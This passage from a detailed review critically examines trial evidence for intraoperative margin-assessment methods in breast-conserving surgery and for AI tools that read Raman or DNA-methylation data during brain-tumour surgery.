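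One centre made the opposite change and stopped routinely freezing margins, relying on permanent histopathology alone. *Clinical outcomes of an intraoperative surgical margin assessment* reports positive margin rates of 14.3% and 16.9% for the two patient groups, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.24). Frozen section may therefore add less in some hospitals than the very low reoperation rates elsewhere suggest.

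Few hospitals copy these programmes, largely for practical reasons. Frozen section adds a median of 20 minutes to the operation, according to *Margin Matters*. The hospital also needs a pathologist on hand and has to pay for the extra work and theatre time. Guidelines have also reduced demand for frozen section, because surgeons removing invasive cancer no longer need to find and widen margins that are merely close.

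### Shaving the whole cavity

A surgeon can also take a thin rim of tissue from every available side of the cavity, whether or not any side looks suspicious. Chagpar and colleagues tested this in SHAVE, a randomised trial of 235 patients published in 2015. *Does cavity margin shaving reduce residual tumor and re‐excision rates* reports that positive margins remained in 19% of the women who had routine shaves and 34% of the others (p = 0.01). *Margin Matters* reports second-operation rates of 10% and 21%. With about 118 women in each group, the true reduction in second operations could be from about 2 to 20 percentage points.

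Wang, Ren and He (2017) combined 26 studies, not all of them randomised, in *Cavity Shaving plus Lumpectomy versus Lumpectomy Alone for Patients with Breast Cancer*. They also found fewer positive margins with cavity shaves, in 16.4% of patients compared with 31.9% without.

The drawback of routine shaves is that they remove more healthy tissue. *Technologies and techniques to improve precision in breast conserving surgery* puts the total volume removed at about 50% larger with them. Patients in the SHAVE trial did not report worse cosmetic results, but according to the review, the breast may still look worse after a simple excision. The review also reports that 10% to 19% of women have positive margins even after routine shaves.

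American breast surgeons recommend a narrower use of shaves. Their consensus statement, *Toolbox to Reduce Lumpectomy Reoperations and Improve Cosmetic Outcome*, suggests considering them for larger tumours and for small ones with extensive cancer inside the ducts, and discourages "tiny shaves" that sample only a small part of a cavity wall. It also tells surgeons to mark the outer edge of each shave, because a pathologist who cannot tell the outside from the inside has to treat any cancer on the surface as a positive margin.

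Surgeons may also change the main operation if they know that shaves will follow. A report from Massachusetts General Hospital found that women who had shaves lost less tissue in total than women who had a lumpectomy alone, apparently because their surgeons removed a smaller piece first. Re-excision rates did not differ. The Claire trial guarded against such changes by concealing each patient's group until the standard operation was over.

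### MarginProbe and the single positive reading

The FDA approved MarginProbe in December 2012 for use alongside standard methods. It was the first device of its kind that the agency had approved. The surgeon holds the probe against the removed lump, and it measures the tissue's electrical properties at radio frequencies in a spot 7 mm across. These properties differ between normal and cancerous tissue. The device gives the surgeon a positive or negative result for each spot, with no image to interpret.

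*A Randomized Prospective Study of Lumpectomy Margin Assessment with Use of MarginProbe* (Schnabel, Boolbol and colleagues, 2014) reports the main trial, which enrolled 596 women at 21 institutions, all with tumours too small or soft to feel. Surgeons removed the lump, checked it by eye and touch, and cut more tissue where a margin seemed close. The investigators then assigned each woman to the device or control arm. In the device arm, the surgeon took five to eight readings on each of the lump's six faces. If any reading on a face was positive, the surgeon had to cut a shave from the matching wall of the cavity.

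Surgeons in the Claire trial could dismiss a mark and usually did, whereas surgeons using MarginProbe had to remove more tissue after every positive reading, even a false one. The probe gave false positives on 53.6% of healthy margins, compared with 16.6% in the control arm, where surgeons relied on their usual checks. But it missed fewer diseased margins (24.8% compared with 66.1%).

The rule that one positive reading out of six requires a cut explains many of the false alarms. In earlier work, the specificity of the readings was 70% to 87%. If a reading on healthy tissue has an 87% chance of being negative and the readings are independent, all six readings on a healthy face would be negative only 43% of the time (0.87⁶). The surgeon would have to cut that face the other 57% of the time. A rule requiring two positive readings would have spared healthy tissue but missed more cancer, and the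 developers chose to miss as little as possible.

The extra cutting cleared more margins. Among women whose lump had at least one positive margin, surgeons found and cut beyond every positive margin in 101 of 163 cases (62%) with the device and in 33 of 147 (22%) without it. At the end of the first operation, 30.9% of women in the device arm and 41.6% of controls still had a positive margin (p = 0.008).

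Re-excisions fell by less, from 77 women to 59 in groups of 298. The difference became statistically significant only after the investigators adjusted for the larger number of women in the device arm who had started with a positive margin (p = 0.097 before, p = 0.018 after). The adjustment is reasonable because this imbalance arose before anyone used the probe, but a benefit that depends on it is not very certain. *Optimizing Surgical Margins in Breast Conservation* describes an earlier trial that reported a larger relative reduction, from 12.7% to 5.6%. *Technologies and techniques to improve precision in breast conserving surgery* mentions a later British randomised trial that did not reproduce the benefit.

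Surgeons removed 87.5 ml of tissue on average in the first operation with MarginProbe and 71.7 ml without it. Nearly all of the difference came from shaves, and most of it from shaves at healthy margins. Control patients then lost more tissue in second operations, which narrowed the overall gap to 8.5 ml. The probe added about five minutes to the operation.

### Lumicell's dye and its threshold for each patient

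Claire and MarginProbe test tissue that has been removed, so the surgeon must then find the matching place in the breast. With Lumicell's system, the surgeon looks for cancer in the cavity itself. Two to six hours before the operation, the patient receives an injection of pegulicianine, a dye that glows only after enzymes have cut it. These enzymes are more active in and around tumours. The surgeon scans the cavity with a handheld camera, and the software highlights regions brighter than a threshold it calculates for each patient from images taken earlier in the operation.

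The main trial, INSITE, ran at 14 American sites from 2019 to 2021. FDA (2024) describes it in a briefing document for its outside advisers. All the women received the dye. As in the Claire trial, surgeons learned each patient's group only after the standard operation. The investigators assigned 357 women to the device and 35 to a control group, which was not meant to be large enough to compare results between the two groups.

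If the software highlighted any part of one side of the cavity, the surgeon was to take a shave there and scan again, up to two shaves per side. The table shows how the readings compared with pathology.

| Reading | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 337 | 371 |
| Negative | 35 | 1,940 | 1,975 |
| Total | 69 | 2,277 | 2,346 |

About nine in ten positive readings were false. At least one guided shave contained cancer in 27 women (7.6%), which met the trial's goal. Sensitivity was 49%, but the lower bound of its confidence interval was 36.4%, short of the goal of more than 40%. FDA's reviewers still considered the performance adequate. In an earlier study without a control arm, the same software had a similar positive predictive value (16 of 165 positive readings were correct).

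Surgeons took guided shaves from 166 women (46%), removing an average of 21.8 ml of extra tissue from each. This is much more than with Claire, where surgeons could ignore the marks, although the share of women with positive margins who had them cleared was similar (7 of 35 with Claire, 9 of 62 with Lumicell). Women who had guided shaves did not seem less satisfied with their breasts, but only about a third of participants answered the three-month questionnaire.

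Unlike the other devices, the dye carries a risk of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Four of 726 patients (0.6%) across Lumicell's studies had one, and the product carries FDA's most prominent type of warning. The advisers still voted 16 to 2 in favour of the system (CancerNetwork, 2024), and FDA approved it in April 2024.

After the standard operation, 62 of the 357 women had positive margins. The guided shaves cleared the margins in nine of them, and FDA credits the system with avoiding a second operation in eight. Barbara Smith, one of the investigators, went further in Mass General Brigham's *fluorescent guide detects residual breast tumor tissue*, saying that the method reduced the need for second surgeries. Her statement fits the eight women who avoided a second operation, but the trial cannot show that the dye was responsible. In eight of the nine women whose margins were cleared,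 the guided shaves contained no cancer.

A shave without cancer can still clear a margin. If cancer touches the ink on the lump but extends no further, the next slice is healthy and its outer edge becomes the new, clean margin. The woman would have benefited just as much if the surgeon had taken that slice without a reason. Pathologists examine only part of the tissue, so they might have missed some cancer in these shaves, though this is unlikely to account for all eight.

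### The results side by side

The table lists the figure with the method first, then the comparison figure. "Before" means the same women at the end of their standard operation.

| Method and source | Design | Compared with | Positive margins | Second operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen section, Tan and colleagues | Series of 161 patients | No comparison | – | 2.5% |
| Routine shaves, Chagpar and colleagues | Randomised, 235 patients | No routine shaves | 19% v 34% | 10% v 21% |
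| Routine shaves, *Cavity Shave Margins in Breast Conservative Surgery* | Retrospective, 594 patients | Checking margins during surgery | 8.9% v 18.5%, including close margins | 5% v 5.5% |
| MarginProbe, Schnabel and colleagues | Randomised, 596 patients | Usual checks, no pathologist | 30.9% v 41.6% | 19.8% v 25.8% |
| Lumicell, FDA | 357 patients in the device arm | Before | 14.8% v 17.4% | 8 patients spared, by FDA's count |
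| Claire, FDA | 206 patients in the device arm | Before | 13.6% v 17.0% | 9.2%, no control figure |

The rows cannot be used to rank the methods. MarginProbe's investigators counted any cancer within 1 mm of the ink as positive, while the Lumicell and Claire trials required invasive cancer to touch the ink, which is one reason the MarginProbe figures are so much higher. The possible improvement also depends on how often a hospital already re-operates. A hospital that re-operates on 5% of its patients cannot reduce its rate by the 11 percentage points seen in the SHAVE trial.

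The table also does not show whether a device could replace the pathologist. Schnabel and colleagues did not allow intraoperative pathology in either arm, and Lumicell's trial excluded patients whose surgeons planned to use frozen section. So neither device's main trial showed that it can reduce second operations where a pathologist already examines the margins during surgery.

### Why second operations fall by less than positive margins

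In the MarginProbe trial, 32 fewer women in the device arm had positive margins, but only 18 fewer had a re-excision. This is partly because many women with positive margins never have another operation. Sometimes the cancer is next to skin or to the sheet of tissue over the chest muscle, where there is nothing left to cut. In other cases, drug treatment is urgent, the woman has another serious illness, or a genetic test changes the plan. Some re-excisions may also have happened after the investigators stopped counting, which could be as early as two months after surgery.

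The extra shaves also created new reasons to re-operate. Each shave has its own outer edge, and if cancer reaches that edge, the woman still has a positive margin.

| Reason for re-excision | MarginProbe | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Positive margin on the main lump | 33 | 62 |
| Positive margin on a shave | 19 | 4 |
| Close margin or other reason | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 59 | 77 |

The device arm had 29 fewer re-excisions for cancer at the edge of the lump, but 15 more for cancer at the edge of a shave, which cancelled about half the gain. Eight women in the device arm had no cancer at the edge of the lump but did have it at the edge of a shave. Their surgeons had found cancer that would otherwise have stayed in the breast unnoticed. It is uncertain whether these women were better off, because radiotherapy and drugs often deal with such small remnants.

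A surgeon also has to clear every positive margin to spare a woman a second operation, and the affected women in this trial had two on average. A device that finds only one of them improves the count of positive margins, but the patient may still need a second operation.

Finally, surgeons differ in which margins they think justify a second operation. In the retrospective study of 594 patients, those who had routine shaves were less than half as likely to have positive or close margins, yet re-excisions were almost equally common in both groups. Surgeons in the comparison group probably chose not to operate again for many of the extra margins. A company that reports only positive margins may therefore be describing an improvement that patients would hardly notice.

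### Good guidance or simply more cutting

Every device in the table led surgeons to remove more tissue, and the SHAVE trial showed that removing more tissue prevents second operations even without a device. A trial that compares guided shaves with no extra shaves therefore cannot separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of removing more tissue. The MarginProbe trial has this limitation too, although it was randomised and had a full control group, because its control surgeons did not take a matching number of extra shaves.

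The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much MarginProbe's readings contributed. The device arm had about 1,790 margins, of which about 326 were diseased. At the reported error rates, the probe marked about 58% of all margins and led surgeons to 75% of the diseased ones. Shaving 58% of the walls at random would have removed tissue at about 58% of the diseased margins, and shaving all six walls would have done so at every one. The readings were better than chance, but much of the benefit could have come from the number of shaves.

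Lumicell's dye may find no more leftover cancer than routine shaving does. Among women whose margins were already clear after the standard operation, 133 had guided shaves, and 19 of them (14%) had cancer in a shave. In the SHAVE trial, where surgeons took shaves without any guidance, 12% of the 76 women with clear margins had cancer in theirs. The dye may still have let surgeons find the cancer while removing less tissue, since they shaved only the highlighted sides. According to FDA, surgeons in another trial of routine shaves removed a median of 36.1 ml of extra tissue, compared with 15.6 ml among women who had guided shaves in INSITE. Any advantage over routine shaving is probably in the tissue spared, but no trial in the table tested that directly.

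The dye's accuracy of 84.1% means little, like Claire's advertised accuracy, because calling every reading negative would have been right 97% of the time. FDA's reviewers compared it instead with the 50% expected from a random test, and argued that it was well above that. The difference in cancer rates is more informative. Cancer was about five times as common after a positive reading (9.2%) as after a negative one (1.8%), though this ratio probably overstates the dye's performance. Positive readings usually led to a shave that a pathologist examined, while for most negative readings the investigators relied on the margin of the tissue already removed, so they would not have counted cancer deeper in the cavity wall.

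INSITE also allowed a fairer comparison. Surgeons photographed the places where they were about to cut their standard shaves, with the highlighting switched off, and the investigators could later check what the software would have marked. Cancer was present in 44 of 239 places with a positive reading (18.4%) and in 54 of 454 with a negative one (11.9%). It was therefore about 1.5 times as common in places with a positive reading, instead of five times. Lumicell suggested that surgeons may have cut slightly away from the places they had photographed, which would make the dye look less accurate than it is.

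To separate the effect of the device's guidance from the effect of removing more tissue, investigators would have to randomise women between guided shaves and the same number of shaves in places chosen without the device. A comparison with routine shaving of the whole cavity would answer the more practical question of whether a device can match the simplest method while removing less tissue. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in re-excisions from 14% to 10%, such trials would need roughly 1,000 women in each group, nearly five times as many as Claire's main analysis included.

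## Brain tumours: AI reading of Raman images beside the pathologist's frozen section

Unlike the breast devices, some AI systems for brain surgery identify the type of tumour. The best-studied ones analyse images from stimulated Raman histology (SRH), which uses a laser to image fresh, unstained tissue in the operating room. In a trial published in 2020, one such system identified brain tumours about as accurately as pathologists did from conventional slides, in roughly a tenth of the time. Two later systems have narrower uses. RapidLymphoma checks for lymphoma, which surgeons usually biopsy rather than remove, and FastGlioma checks for tumour left at the edge of the cavity. The evidence for all three concerns how well they read tissue, and no published trial appears to show that they changed how surgeons operated or improved patients' outcomes.

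### From fresh tissue to a diagnosis in under 150 seconds

A technician presses about 3 mm³ of fresh tissue onto a slide and puts it into a microscope near the operating table. The microscope shines two laser beams on the tissue. When the difference between their frequencies matches the frequency at which a chemical bond vibrates, energy passes from one beam to the other, and the microscope records the change point by point. It does this at two settings, one for bonds common in fats and one for bonds common in proteins and DNA.

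Hou, Kondepudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery* that the method needs no dye because the signal's strength is proportional to the amount of each substance. Fatty white matter is bright at the first setting. Subtracting that image from the one taken at the second setting makes the cell nuclei stand out. Software then colours the result to resemble a stained slide, so a pathologist can read it on a screen in the operating room or elsewhere. The imaging does not destroy the tissue, so the laboratory can still use it for permanent histopathology.

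In the 2020 trial, imaging one square millimetre took about two minutes. The software cut the image into overlapping patches of 300 by 300 pixels and passed each patch through a neural network trained on about 2.5 million patches from 415 patients. For each patch, the network gave probabilities for 13 classes: nine tumour types, three kinds of non-tumour brain tissue, and "nondiagnostic". The software discarded the nondiagnostic patches and added up the probabilities from the rest. This took about another 15 seconds.

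In the last step, the software reported normal brain if more than 90% of the total probability fell on non-tumour tissue. Otherwise it set the non-tumour classes to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 100%. The developers chose this rule because many samples contain both tumour and normal brain. For a sample scored 85% normal, 10% malignant glioma (a fast-growing tumour of the brain's supporting cells) and 5% lower-grade glioma, the software would report malignant glioma at 67%. That number is the probability of malignant glioma if the sample contains tumour, but a surgeon could easily mistake it for the probability that the sample contains tumour.

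### The 2020 trial: equal accuracy, different errors

The neurosurgeon Todd Hollon and colleagues ran the trial at the University of Michigan, Columbia University and the University of Miami from April 2018 to February 2019. They split each patient's specimen in two and randomly assigned one half to the pathologist and the other to the AI. They later checked both readings against permanent histopathology.

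| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist right | 247 | 14 | 261 |
| Pathologist wrong | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 264 | 14 | 278 |

The investigators reported an accuracy of 94.6% for the AI and 93.9% for the pathologists. The AI's counts work out to 95.0%, however, and Hou and colleagues' review gives 93.1%, which matches neither figure. The difference between the AI and the pathologists is far too small to show that either is better. The trial's goal was only to show that the AI was not clearly worse, with a minimum accuracy of 91%.

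About half the patients had a meningioma or a pituitary tumour, which the pathologists always recognised and the AI missed twice. Among the other 137 patients, the AI was right in 91% and the pathologists in 88%. The pathologists knew the patients' histories and had seen their scans, while the AI had only the image.

The AI and the pathologists never misdiagnosed the same patient. Each made so few errors that chance alone would produce less than one shared error on average, so this is not evidence that they complement each other unusually well. It does suggest that their errors were largely independent, which is still useful. When the two agreed, they were right in all 247 cases, so the true error rate for agreed diagnoses is probably below about 1.2%.

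When the AI and the pathologist disagreed, the AI was right in 17 cases and the pathologist in 14. These numbers alone would have given a surgeon little reason to prefer either diagnosis, though the details of the case might help. Ten of the pathologists' 17 errors were malignant gliomas that they took for something else, such as a metastasis (a cancer that has spread from another organ). In one of these, the AI gave a 73.4% probability of malignant glioma. Nine of the AI's 14 errors were also in gliomas and related tumours, which can look alike under the microscope but very different on a scan.

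In three cases, the pathologist said "glioma" without giving a grade. The investigators compared this answer with the AI's combined probability for all gliomas, so that the missing grade did not count as an error.

### Tumours the network had never learned

A network with 13 classes can only choose among those 13, even when the patient has something else. To catch such cases, the developers measured how far a sample's features lay from the typical features of each class:

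M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of features the network computes for the sample, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary. A large M means the sample resembles none of the known classes. The developers combined the values of M from seven layers of the network and set the cut-off using rare tumours they had imaged before the trial.

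Thirteen patients in the trial had tumours of nine rare types outside the training set. The method flagged all 13 instead of diagnosing them, and flagged none of the others. With only 13 cases, though, the true detection rate could be as low as about 75%.

The investigators left these 13 patients out of the accuracy figures, along with 11 whose specimens were too poor to image. The AI gave a correct diagnosis for 264 of the 302 patients enrolled (87.4%), which is closer to how often a surgeon who sent a sample would have received a correct answer from it. This lower figure does not show that the AI was less accurate than the pathologists, who were not scored on the excluded patients either.

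### What reached the surgeon

The SRH images were available in the operating rooms, but the investigators did not follow patients' outcomes or report whether surgeons looked at the AI's diagnosis or changed an operation because of it. The surgeons had the usual intraoperative consultation in every case. If they had followed the AI instead, they would have had the right diagnosis in the 17 cases the pathologist misread and the wrong one in 14 that the pathologist read correctly.

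Studies of routine use have mostly measured time. Hou and colleagues cite a one-year study at New York University in which the median time to diagnosis was 3.7 minutes with SRH and 31 minutes with frozen section. At the University of Miami, SRH was about 30 minutes faster, and diagnoses from SRH images largely agreed with those from conventional slides. These results are for SRH as an imaging method, and its speed is useful even if a pathologist reads the images without AI.

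The time saved may matter most in a needle biopsy, where the surgeon cannot see the tumour and has to wait to learn whether the needle has hit it. After their trial, Hollon and colleagues imaged eight such biopsies and estimated that the method could shorten the operation from 60–90 minutes to 20–30, though they did not measure the difference. Needle samples are small, and a Cologne group found that the AI's accuracy depended on the size of the sample.

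A few researchers produced most of this work. *Shining a light on brain tumors*, a review of Raman methods in surgery, notes that one research group developed three SRH-based systems, including DeepGlioma, which predicts a glioma's genetic type. Hollon and Daniel Orringer, who led much of the research, hold shares in Invenio Imaging, which makes the microscope. This doesn't make the results wrong, but confirmation by outside groups would carry more weight than another study by the same group.

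### When the answer is lymphoma

For many brain tumours, the surgeon removes as much as is safe, whatever the exact diagnosis. Primary central nervous system lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells that starts in the brain or nearby, is an exception. Doctors treat it mainly with drugs, so the surgeon normally takes only enough tissue for a diagnosis. A surgeon who learns during the operation that the tumour is a lymphoma can stop. If the pathologist mistakes it for a metastasis or a glioma, the surgeon may go on to perform a resection the patient does not need.

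Lymphoma is hard to recognise quickly. It can look like a glioma or a metastasis on a scan and under the microscope, and the steroids many patients receive before surgery kill lymphoma cells, making diagnosis harder still. Reinecke, Maroouf and colleagues (2024), in *Fast intraoperative detection of primary CNS lymphoma*, cite accuracies from 30.8% to 89.6% for conventional intraoperative methods. Even permanent histopathology reached only 82.2% in some patient groups.

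The first network in their system, RapidLymphoma, removes patches that show normal brain or no usable tissue. A second network converts each remaining patch into a list of 2,048 numbers. The developers trained this second network without using any diagnoses. They gave it two altered copies of the same patch, for example one flipped and one blurred, and adjusted it to make the two lists match. They minimised 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists, so a perfect match scores zero. Finally, they used cases with known diagnoses to train a single layer that turns the list into a probability of lymphoma.

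The surgeon and pathologist receive an overall probability within three minutes, and a map of the sample in which red means lymphoma, blue means something else and white means uncertain.

### All 25 lymphomas found, with six false alarms

Reinecke and colleagues tested the system on 160 patients in New York, Cologne, Michigan and Vienna. It recognised all 25 lymphomas (100% sensitivity) and ruled out lymphoma in 129 of the other 135 patients (95.6% specificity). They reported a balanced accuracy, the average of the two, of 97.81%.

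The comparison with frozen section covers only the 18 of 25 lymphoma cases in which pathologists had done one. They recognised 14 (77.8%) and mistook two for metastases, one for a glioma-type tumour and one for an epithelioid tumour. The abstract of the journal version, *Fast intraoperative detection of primary CNS lymphoma* (2024), gives 77.77%, which matches 14 of 18, whereas the preprint's abstract gave 78.94%, which would fit 15 of 19.

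In those 18 patients, the AI was right four times when the pathologist was wrong, and never the reverse. Four cases are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125 by an exact test). The comparison also covers only patients who had lymphoma. Reinecke and colleagues do not report how often pathologists mistook another tumour for lymphoma on frozen section, so we can't tell whether pathologists would have raised more or fewer false alarms than the AI, which raised six. A pathologist who diagnoses lymphoma only when very sure will miss some cases but seldom stop a resection by mistake.

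Reinecke and colleagues argue in their preprint that specificity matters more than sensitivity in this setting, because treatment differs so much between lymphoma and other tumours. They cite the system's few missed lymphomas as evidence of high specificity, but few missed cases mean high sensitivity, and they swap the two terms elsewhere as well. By the usual definitions, specificity was the weaker result. If specificity does matter more, the six false alarms deserve more attention than the perfect detection rate.

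### What a "lymphoma" call is worth

In the trial, the system classified 31 tumours as lymphoma, and 25 of them were, a positive predictive value of 81%. Nearly 16% of the trial's patients had lymphoma, but it makes up only 3–4% of central nervous system tumours. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to other groups.

| Patients | With lymphoma | Correct "lymphoma" calls | False "lymphoma" calls | Positive predictive value |
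|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 in the trial | 25 | 25 | 6 | 81% |
| 1,000, if 3% have lymphoma | 30 | 30 | 43 | 41% |
| 1,000, if 30% have lymphoma | 300 | 300 | 31 | 91% |

More than half of the system's "lymphoma" calls would be wrong if a hospital ran it on every brain tumour, but most would be right if surgeons used it only when the scan already suggested lymphoma. To judge a call, the surgeon therefore needs to know how likely lymphoma was beforehand. The 91% may be too high, because tumours that resemble lymphoma on a scan may also resemble it under the microscope.

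With 6 errors in 135 patients, the false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 9%. Reinecke and colleagues also tested the system on two further groups, one of 420 patients with lymphoma or glioma and one of 59 with lymphoma or a metastasis. Pan describes these as independent cohorts, but the lymphoma images in both came from the same 25 patients as before. Only the other tumours were new, so these tests provide no new evidence about sensitivity.

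If the system again recognised all 25 lymphomas, as it should on the same images, the balanced accuracies of 95.44% and 95.57% imply a specificity of about 91% in both groups. That is a false alarm rate of about 9%, twice the rate in the main trial. At that rate, with lymphoma in 3% of patients, only about one in four "lymphoma" calls would be right.

A "not lymphoma" result is much more reliable than a "lymphoma" result, which would stop the operation. The system missed no lymphoma patient, and when few patients have the disease, nearly all "not lymphoma" results would be correct even if the system occasionally missed a case. But this result seldom changes anything, since a surgeon who planned a resection would carry on.

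The six false alarms were four glioblastomas, the most aggressive common glioma, and two lung cancer metastases. Surgeons usually try to remove both, so stopping because of the AI's diagnosis could have left tumour behind. Reinecke and colleagues attribute the errors to densely packed, uniform cells that resemble lymphoma, and to poor images from small samples with blood or crushed tissue. If an image is poor, the surgeon could take another sample, which takes only a few more minutes.

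Training also affects the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Reinecke and colleagues built a second version that learned directly from diagnosed cases. Like the version they preferred, it recognised all 25 patients with lymphoma, but it raised only three false alarms. In the hypothetical group with 3% lymphoma, that would give a positive predictive value of about 58% instead of 41%. However, it missed lymphoma on 11 of 69 slides, compared with one for the preferred version. Some patients had several slides, so correct readings could outweigh a wrong one, but a surgeon with a single small biopsy may have only one slide.

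Most of the lymphoma patients were having a needle biopsy, so their surgeons were not planning to remove the tumour. For these patients, a rapid answer could mainly have confirmed that the needle had collected usable tissue. Patients have most to gain when their surgeon expects another tumour and is ready to resect it, but in that group lymphoma is rarer and a "lymphoma" result is less reliable. Reinecke and colleagues do not report any operation that a surgeon stopped or extended because of the result. Pan also points out that tests at four large specialist hospitals do not show that patients benefit, or that performance would be similar in smaller hospitals.

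A separate study of 126 images from 40 lymphoma patients at one hospital somewhat supports the general approach. Hou and colleagues report that a Freiburg group reached similar accuracy with an openly available pathology network and much less training data.

### Scoring the edge of a glioma

The surgeon often knows the diagnosis of a diffuse glioma, but the tumour spreads thinly into the surrounding brain and has no visible border. So after removing the main mass, the surgeon has to judge how much tumour remains in the cavity wall and whether it is safe to take more.

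Navigation systems already show surgeons the position of an instrument on scans, and some hospitals can repeat the MRI during the operation, though this takes over half an hour. Before the operation, surgeons can also give the patient 5-ALA, a drug that makes many malignant gliomas glow red under blue-violet light. But MRI cannot show scattered tumour cells, and the glow is often weak at the tumour's edge and in slower-growing gliomas.

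FastGlioma gives each sample from the cavity wall a score from 0 (normal brain) to 1 (dense tumour). Kondepudi, Pekmezci and colleagues first trained it on about four million unlabelled SRH patches from more than 11,000 specimens (*Foundation models for fast, label-free detection of glioma infiltration*, 2024). They then refined it on only about 100 images that three neuropathologists had graded as normal, atypical cells, sparse tumour or dense tumour. In this stage, the network compared the images in pairs and learned to rank them by the amount of tumour.

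An SRH image takes about 100 seconds at full resolution and 10 seconds at a lower resolution. Using the lower-resolution images reduced FastGlioma's performance by less than 1%. Imaging samples from ten places around the cavity would therefore take under two minutes instead of about 17, not counting the time to take and load the samples. This makes repeated checks more practical than with frozen section, which takes 20 minutes or more.

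The main test involved 220 patients in San Francisco, New York and Vienna. FastGlioma's average area under the curve was 92.1%, which means roughly that, given one sample with more tumour and one with less, it would score the first higher 92 times in 100. Its scores also followed the pathologists' four grades fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.77.

The score measures how much tumour is in the sample. Even with a perfect reading, the surgeon must still judge whether that part of the brain can be removed safely, which is the harder part of the decision. The surgeon may stop at a high score next to an area that controls speech but continue at the same score elsewhere.

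### The comparison in 129 patients

Reports of FastGlioma often compare it with existing guidance, giving figures of 3.8% and 24%, but they differ on what these percentages mean. UCSF (2024) reported that high-risk tissue remained in 3.8% of patients "for whom FastGlioma had been applied", compared with 24% of those without it. Hou and colleagues also describe two "arms", with dense residual tumour in 5 of 129 patients and 31 of 129.

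The same patients must have been on both sides of this comparison, because the study had 129 patients in total, according to Kondepudi and colleagues, and two separate groups of 129 would have needed 258. The comparison doesn't appear to be a trial in which surgeons left less tumour behind because they had the AI, although it sounds like one. University of Michigan's *AI Breakthrough Helps Spot Brain Tumor Tissue That Can Be Missed* describes the percentages as shares of high-risk tumour that each method failed to detect, and NCI, the US National Cancer Institute, refers to "simulated trials".

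The results most plausibly mean that FastGlioma would have missed dense tumour in 5 patients, while navigation and fluorescence missed it in 31. This large difference suggests that surgeons relying on current methods leave behind tumour that an SRH image could reveal. It does not show that surgeons removed that tumour, and some of it may have been in places where they would have refused to cut whatever the score.

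The two percentages also do not include false alarms. A surgeon who acts on a falsely high score removes healthy brain, and the patient may lose function that later surgery cannot restore.

FastGlioma is also limited to the tissue the surgeon samples. Each image covers 1 to 10 square millimetres, a small part of the cavity wall. Pan describes a study of 22 prostate operations in which readings of SRH images had a sensitivity of 83% but identified only 43% of the patients with positive margins during surgery, presumably because the surgeons had not sampled every diseased spot. ecancer describes a newer platform that images glioma tissue in three dimensions within 30 minutes, which could reduce the problem within each specimen. Researchers have tested it on tissue from 17 patients, and its AI improves and colours the images instead of scoring them.

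### From a high score to a different operation

Hou and colleagues describe one patient whose surgeon used FastGlioma during the first operation. The system detected tumour at the inner edge of the cavity, and the tumour later grew back at that spot. They present the case as evidence that the system can guide surgery and might prolong survival. The recurrence is good evidence that the system had detected real tumour, but they do not report whether the surgeon removed more tissue after the warning. Either the warning did not change the operation, or it led the surgeon to remove more tissue and the tumour
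 still grew back.

The same review, published in February 2026 by the developers and their collaborators, names no trial in which the score decided whether surgeons continued a resection, and none seems to have appeared since. Intraoperative MRI and 5-ALA have stronger evidence for guiding resection, because randomised trials have compared glioma surgery with and without each. FastGlioma may detect more tumour than either, but nobody has yet shown that it leads surgeons to remove more.

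Removing more tumour would probably help some patients. *Neurooncology*, a 2026 overview of the field, describes growing evidence that patients live longer when surgeons remove tissue beyond the visible tumour. Much of this kind of evidence is hard to interpret because surgeons can remove more from patients whose tumours are in safer places, and those patients may do better anyway.

Better guidance also does not guarantee longer survival, even when surgeons remove more of the tumour. Pan cites a retrospective study of 115 brain tumour patients, 39 of whom had surgery with a mixed-reality display that projected scan data into the surgeon's view. These 39 had less tumour left afterwards than the patients whose surgeons used standard navigation, but did not live longer.

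## Brain tumours: a DNA classifier that may decline to answer

The systems that read Raman images diagnose a brain tumour from how its cells look. Sturgeon, a neural network developed in the Netherlands, uses chemical marks on the tumour's DNA instead, and it abstains when its confidence is too low. In the first 25 operations in which its developers tried it, Sturgeon identified the tumour correctly in 18 and abstained in seven. The result takes up to 90 minutes, so the surgeon receives it long after the frozen section result but often before the operation ends.

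Doctors at the Princess Máxima Center, a children's cancer hospital in Utrecht, now use such results to help decide how much tumour to remove. They write that DNA results change the surgical plan in roughly 10–20% of cases, but only one of the three studies they cite could have detected such changes.

### Chemical marks that identify a tumour

Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA, mostly at CpG sites, where the DNA letter C comes just before a G. The tags help control which genes the cell uses without changing the genetic code. *ROBIN* (Deacon, Cahyani and colleagues, 2025) explains that dividing cells pass on the pattern of tags, so a tumour keeps a trace of the cell type it came from even when its cells no longer resemble that type. Tumours that look alike under the microscope can therefore have different methylation patterns.

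Pathologists already use these patterns for the final diagnosis. According to *Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data*, the current version of the standard classifier distinguishes up to 184 tumour categories, but the laboratory methods it relies on take days or weeks. In Nottingham, where Deacon and colleagues work, results took 33 days on average, including 12 days before the sample reached the specialist laboratory.

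The usual laboratory method is an array, a chip that measures several hundred thousand fixed CpG sites. Nanopore sequencing is faster. The sequencer draws single strands of DNA through tiny pores and records how each strand changes an electric current. A methylated C changes the current differently from an ordinary one, so the sequencer reads the methyl tags together with the genetic code. The data from each strand are available as soon as it has passed through.

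An operation leaves time to sequence only 0.5% to 4% of the DNA sites on the array, and nobody can predict which ones.

### Training on simulated operations

An earlier team in Oslo dealt with the missing sites by building a new classifier for each patient during the operation, using only the sites the sequencer happened to cover. Each round of analysis took a median of 28 minutes (Djirackor, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2021).

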